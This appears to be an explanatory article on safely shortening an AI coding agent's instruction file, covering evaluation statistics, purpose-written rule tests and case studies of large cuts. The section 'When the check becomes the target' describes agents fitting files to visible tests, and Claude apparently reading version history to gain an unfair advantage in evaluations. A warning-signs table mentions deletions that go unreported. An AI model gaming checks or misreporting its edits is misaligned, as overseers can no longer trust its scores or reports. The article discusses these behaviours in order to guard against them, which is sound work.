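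Choosing the tasks carefully can reduce the amount of testing needed. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) looked for tasks in a coding benchmark where the result of a single run reliably correlates with the full score. He repeatedly sampled one published run per task and agent setup. Only 22 of 113 tasks kept a correlation of at least 0.50 with the full score in 95% of the samples.

Conn then used a small set of selected tasks to revise an agent's skills and instructions. The cost of an evaluation fell from $4.18 to $1.75, and the score rose from 36.46% to 42.36%. The saving was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the higher score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.326). All 13 evaluations together cost $27.86, so this kind of comparison is affordable, but detecting a change in quality takes more evaluations than detecting a change in cost.

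A developer who finds no significant difference may have run too few tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for such cases. Tasks that the agent already fails with the old file don't help, because the new file can't make those results worse.

### Why an average misses a rare loss

A comparison can't reveal the loss of a rule that none of its tasks needs, no matter how many times the tasks are repeated. If a rule matters in a fraction q of tasks, the probability that a random set of n tasks includes none that need it is (1 − q)^n.

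| Random tasks in the set | Chance that none needs the rule, if it matters in 1 task in 100 | If it matters in 1 task in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

A suite of 20 to 50 recent tasks would therefore probably miss a rule that matters in 1 task in 100. The cleanup rule matters even less often. If a team gives its agents 2,000 tasks a year and the rule matters in two of them, even a suite of 300 tasks would miss it about three times in four.

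A test set that includes a relevant task may still not reveal the loss. Suppose the rule matters in 1 task in 100 and that, without it, the agent runs the script in 30% of those tasks. Each random task then has a 0.3% chance of revealing the loss, and a set of 300 has a 59% chance. The failure would also be easy to overlook among the ordinary ones.

This loss lowers the average score by 0.3 points. The number of runs needed to detect a change is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a 1-point change takes four times as many runs as a 2-point change. A 0.3-point change would take about 400 runs of the 500-task benchmark.

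If the shorter file raises success by 1 point on ordinary tasks but lowers it by 30 points on the 1% of tasks that need the rule, the average still rises by about 0.7 points. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in software built on language models, where a new version can improve overall but fail at tasks the old one handled. They divide a test suite into slices of related tasks and look for slices where performance has dropped. A developer could do this by hand, with separate scores for scheduled jobs, database changes and logging, although a slice of three or four tasks needs many repeated runs.

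### A task for each protected rule

For protected rules, writing the tasks is better than sampling them. To test the cleanup rule, the developer can set up a safe copy of the project and replace the script with a stand-in that only records when it is run. A status file shows that a billing export is in progress. The developer then tells the agent that the disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space, without mentioning the export. The agent fails if it runs the stand-in.

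If the failure rate is again 30%, ten runs of this task have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. A single run has only a 30% chance, so the repeats are essential. The ten runs are also far more likely to produce a failure than running 300 random tasks once each.

A clean result also takes many runs to establish. After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends looking at the chance that an agent succeeds every time, which is p^k for k attempts with success rate p. An agent that follows the cleanup rule 95% of the time has a 60% chance of following it ten times in a row, which would cover five years of billing exports at two a year. If that isn't good enough, the team needs a hook or a change to the script.

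Each new task needs two extra checks:

- **With the rule deleted:** If the agent still never runs the script, the task can't detect the loss of the rule.
- **With no export in progress:** The agent should now run the script. Without this version, a file that made the agent refuse all maintenance would pass.

When Anthropic built tests for web search, it learned to include both cases where the model should search and cases where it should not, because a model tested only on the first kind might end up searching for almost everything.

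An AI model can draft the tasks. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract the rules from a prompt, then write tests for each rule and for its opposite. These tests exposed more violations than general tests did on all four models, and the tests based on opposites exposed the most. The opposite of the cleanup rule is something like "run the cleanup script whenever the disk is full", which suggests a task where running the script is tempting.

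Their tool handles only single-input prompts, though, and agents work over many steps. They ran each test once and had another model judge the results. About 11% of the extracted rules weren't in the original prompt, so a person should check the drafts.

A recorded incident is another good source. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that reruns chosen steps of an agent's recorded work and uses the recorded results for the rest. If an agent caused the original billing failure and the team kept the record, they could put a new agent in the same situation without running a real export.

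Anthropic's course page includes an invented case that closely resembles the deleted cleanup rule. An insurer trims its instruction file to fit on a page and drops a line that forbids logging the contents of requests and responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. But one untagged free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number, and the agent logs them. The project's tests and its privacy script still pass, and only a check written for the deleted rule fails. The example runs each task once, so it could miss a rule that the agent breaks only occasionally.

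Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The example file needs far fewer runs if losing a rule has a large effect. Ten runs for each of its 42 rules is 420 runs. At 40 cents each, close to GPT-5.2's cost per task in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, they would cost about $170. Writing the 42 tasks would probably cost more than running them. A developer short of time should start with rules whose violation can't be undone.

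### Keeping the old version

The developer should commit the cut separately from other changes, with separate commits for removing duplicates, moving text and deleting other text, so that the team can reverse the deletions without losing the rest. If the team restores the old text, it should keep any rules that people have added since the cut.

It's also best not to change anything else that week. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use. A team that shortens its file and switches models on the same day will have similar trouble finding the cause of a failure.

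Anthropic now plans to add a waiting period to prompt changes that might reduce quality. This works for problems that appear every day, but two weeks without a problem are almost no evidence about a rule that matters twice a year. For the cleanup rule, the team should keep the deleted lines and their reasons easy to find until at least one billing export has been completed with the new file.

### Anthropic's 80% cut

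Large cuts can work well. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The system prompt is the text Anthropic gives the model in every session, and it is separate from each project's instruction file.

Anthropic had found that its rules were too strict and sometimes clashed. A single request could contain instructions both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments. In the old prompt, Anthropic instructed the model to write no comments by default because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code instead. Anthropic also dropped tool-use examples because newer models tended to follow them too closely.

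Instructions for code review and verification moved into skills, and directions for using tools moved into the tools' descriptions. So although the prompt became 80% shorter, less than 80% of the guidance disappeared.

The report is good evidence that a company with many tests and close knowledge of its models can make a very large cut without obvious harm. In its advice for GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, OpenAI similarly reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10% to 15% and used 41% to 66% fewer tokens in a sample of internal runs.

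However, "no measurable loss" depends on what Anthropic measured, and the company hasn't published the tasks, the number of runs or the smallest drop it could have detected. The evaluations are also a proxy. If the team kept deleting lines as long as the scores didn't drop, lines that no evaluation covered would have been the easiest to delete. Nothing in the report shows that this happened, but the scores alone couldn't rule it out.

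When asked whether the Claude Code team could be sure a prompt change was an improvement, Cat Wu told Willison, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the team mainly optimises for capability on well-defined tasks and is still adding tests for behaviour that annoys users. Older models still get the full prompt, so one short file may not suit every model a team's agents run on.

Such tests can miss a decline, as happened with an earlier change that added an instruction rather than cutting one. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

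Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change and to keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. The 80% cut came three months later, which makes the result more credible, but the July report doesn't describe how the team applied those controls.

The cut also provides less evidence about rules like the cleanup rule, because Anthropic mostly describes removing general advice that a capable model can work out from the code. It recommends devoting most of an instruction file to the project's own pitfalls.

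### A 62% cut with every rule traced

In August 2026, a developer named Rajiv took nearly the opposite approach, tracing every rule but not measuring the agent's behaviour. Rajiv writes in *I cut my agent’s instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* that the file had grown to 54,825 bytes, just under a self-imposed limit of 55,000. Rajiv cut it to 21,026 bytes, and from 465 lines to 122.

Rajiv listed 62 rules and gave each a main destination:

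- 25 stayed in the main file because they always apply
- 28 went to skills for particular tasks
- 6 became automatic checks, with a mention in the main file
- 3 went to reference files

Some rules had to be kept in more than one place. For example, a hook can block an agent from sending messages with tools the hook recognises, but it may miss a new tool, so the written prohibition also stayed.

The most useful step was opening each destination before deleting anything. Several rules that Rajiv remembered being in a skill were only in private notes, and one was only in a session log. Rajiv filled these gaps first, rewrote the main file last and kept the original. An agent that assumed the writing skill covered those rules would have lost them.

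Rajiv also found that the size limit applied to one way of installing the file but not to another. A team should try an oversized file on every route that can change the installed version.

This is one person's account, and Rajiv judged whether the new wording kept the meaning of the old. That judgement matters because Rajiv compressed the main rules to between one and four lines each. In a small downloadable example, a script checks where five invented rules ended up, but Rajiv marks the agent's behaviour for all five as "unmeasured". Like the presence test, the script would miss an added line that contradicts a rule. Of the 62 rules, 28 now depend mainly on the agent loading the right skill, and Rajiv tells readers to check in a fresh session that it does.

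### When the check becomes the target

If the agent that shortens the file can read the test tasks, it can keep the rules they cover and cut the others. A rule with a good task of its own is safe, since the agent must keep it working to pass, but everything without a task is at risk.

Held-out tasks, like SpecBench's hidden tests, reduce that risk, but only if they are well hidden. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The procedure in Anthropic's course deletes the tests from the agent's copy of the project and grades the work with a copy of the tests made beforehand.

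Someone has to write and maintain these tasks, and the developer can't use them freely for feedback. Once the developer tells the agent that it failed the export task, for example, that task is no longer held out.

To deal with this, a team can rotate tasks, moving each one to the visible set after its result has influenced an edit and writing a replacement. This takes more writing and makes scores harder to compare, because a drop from March to June may only mean that the June tasks were harder. The team can keep the tests based on real incidents permanently and rotate the rest.

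Someone who didn't set the 200-line target should also review the cut, because whoever set it has a reason to accept any file that meets it. For the billing rules, someone on the payments team would be a good choice. The reviewer should see the removed lines and the reasons for removing them, and should be able to restore a line without deleting another. Reading 120 lines at half a minute each takes an hour, plus time for questions, and reviewers who are tired or don't know the material will miss things. The Claude Code team requires a named owner to approve any change to its system prompt. This makes someone responsible, but the owner may not be independent if they also chose the target.

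All of these checks can be gamed. The risk grows with the number of attempts, so a single cut checked with a few hidden tasks and an outside reviewer is fairly safe. If an agent trims the file every month against the same tests, the file will gradually come to fit those tests.

### Warning signs

Some signs of a bad cut are visible in the text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to tell the model not to substitute fewer lines or dense one-liners for simplicity in code, and the same advice applies to an instruction file. Other signs appear only in the test results or the agent's record.

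| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The longest line is several times longer than before | The agent joined rules to lower the count |
| A topic is still there, but its names, numbers or conditions are gone | A specific rule has become vague |
| The agent's record covers fewer lines than the comparison of the two files | Some deletions went unreported |
| Dozens of lines have the same reason, such as "outdated" | The agent judged them as a group and may not have checked each one |
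| The agent asked no questions about lines that nobody can explain | It may have guessed what they were for |
| A moved rule is in its new file, but that file didn't load during the test | The rule is missing when the agent needs it |
| The average score is steady, but one group of tasks got worse | The cut removed something that only those tasks need |
| A rule's test passes even with the rule deleted | The test can't detect the loss of that rule |
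| Visible tests pass and held-out tasks fail | Someone fitted the file to the visible tests |
| The reviewer hears "that would put us over 200" as a reason not to restore a line | The number has replaced the purpose of the cut |
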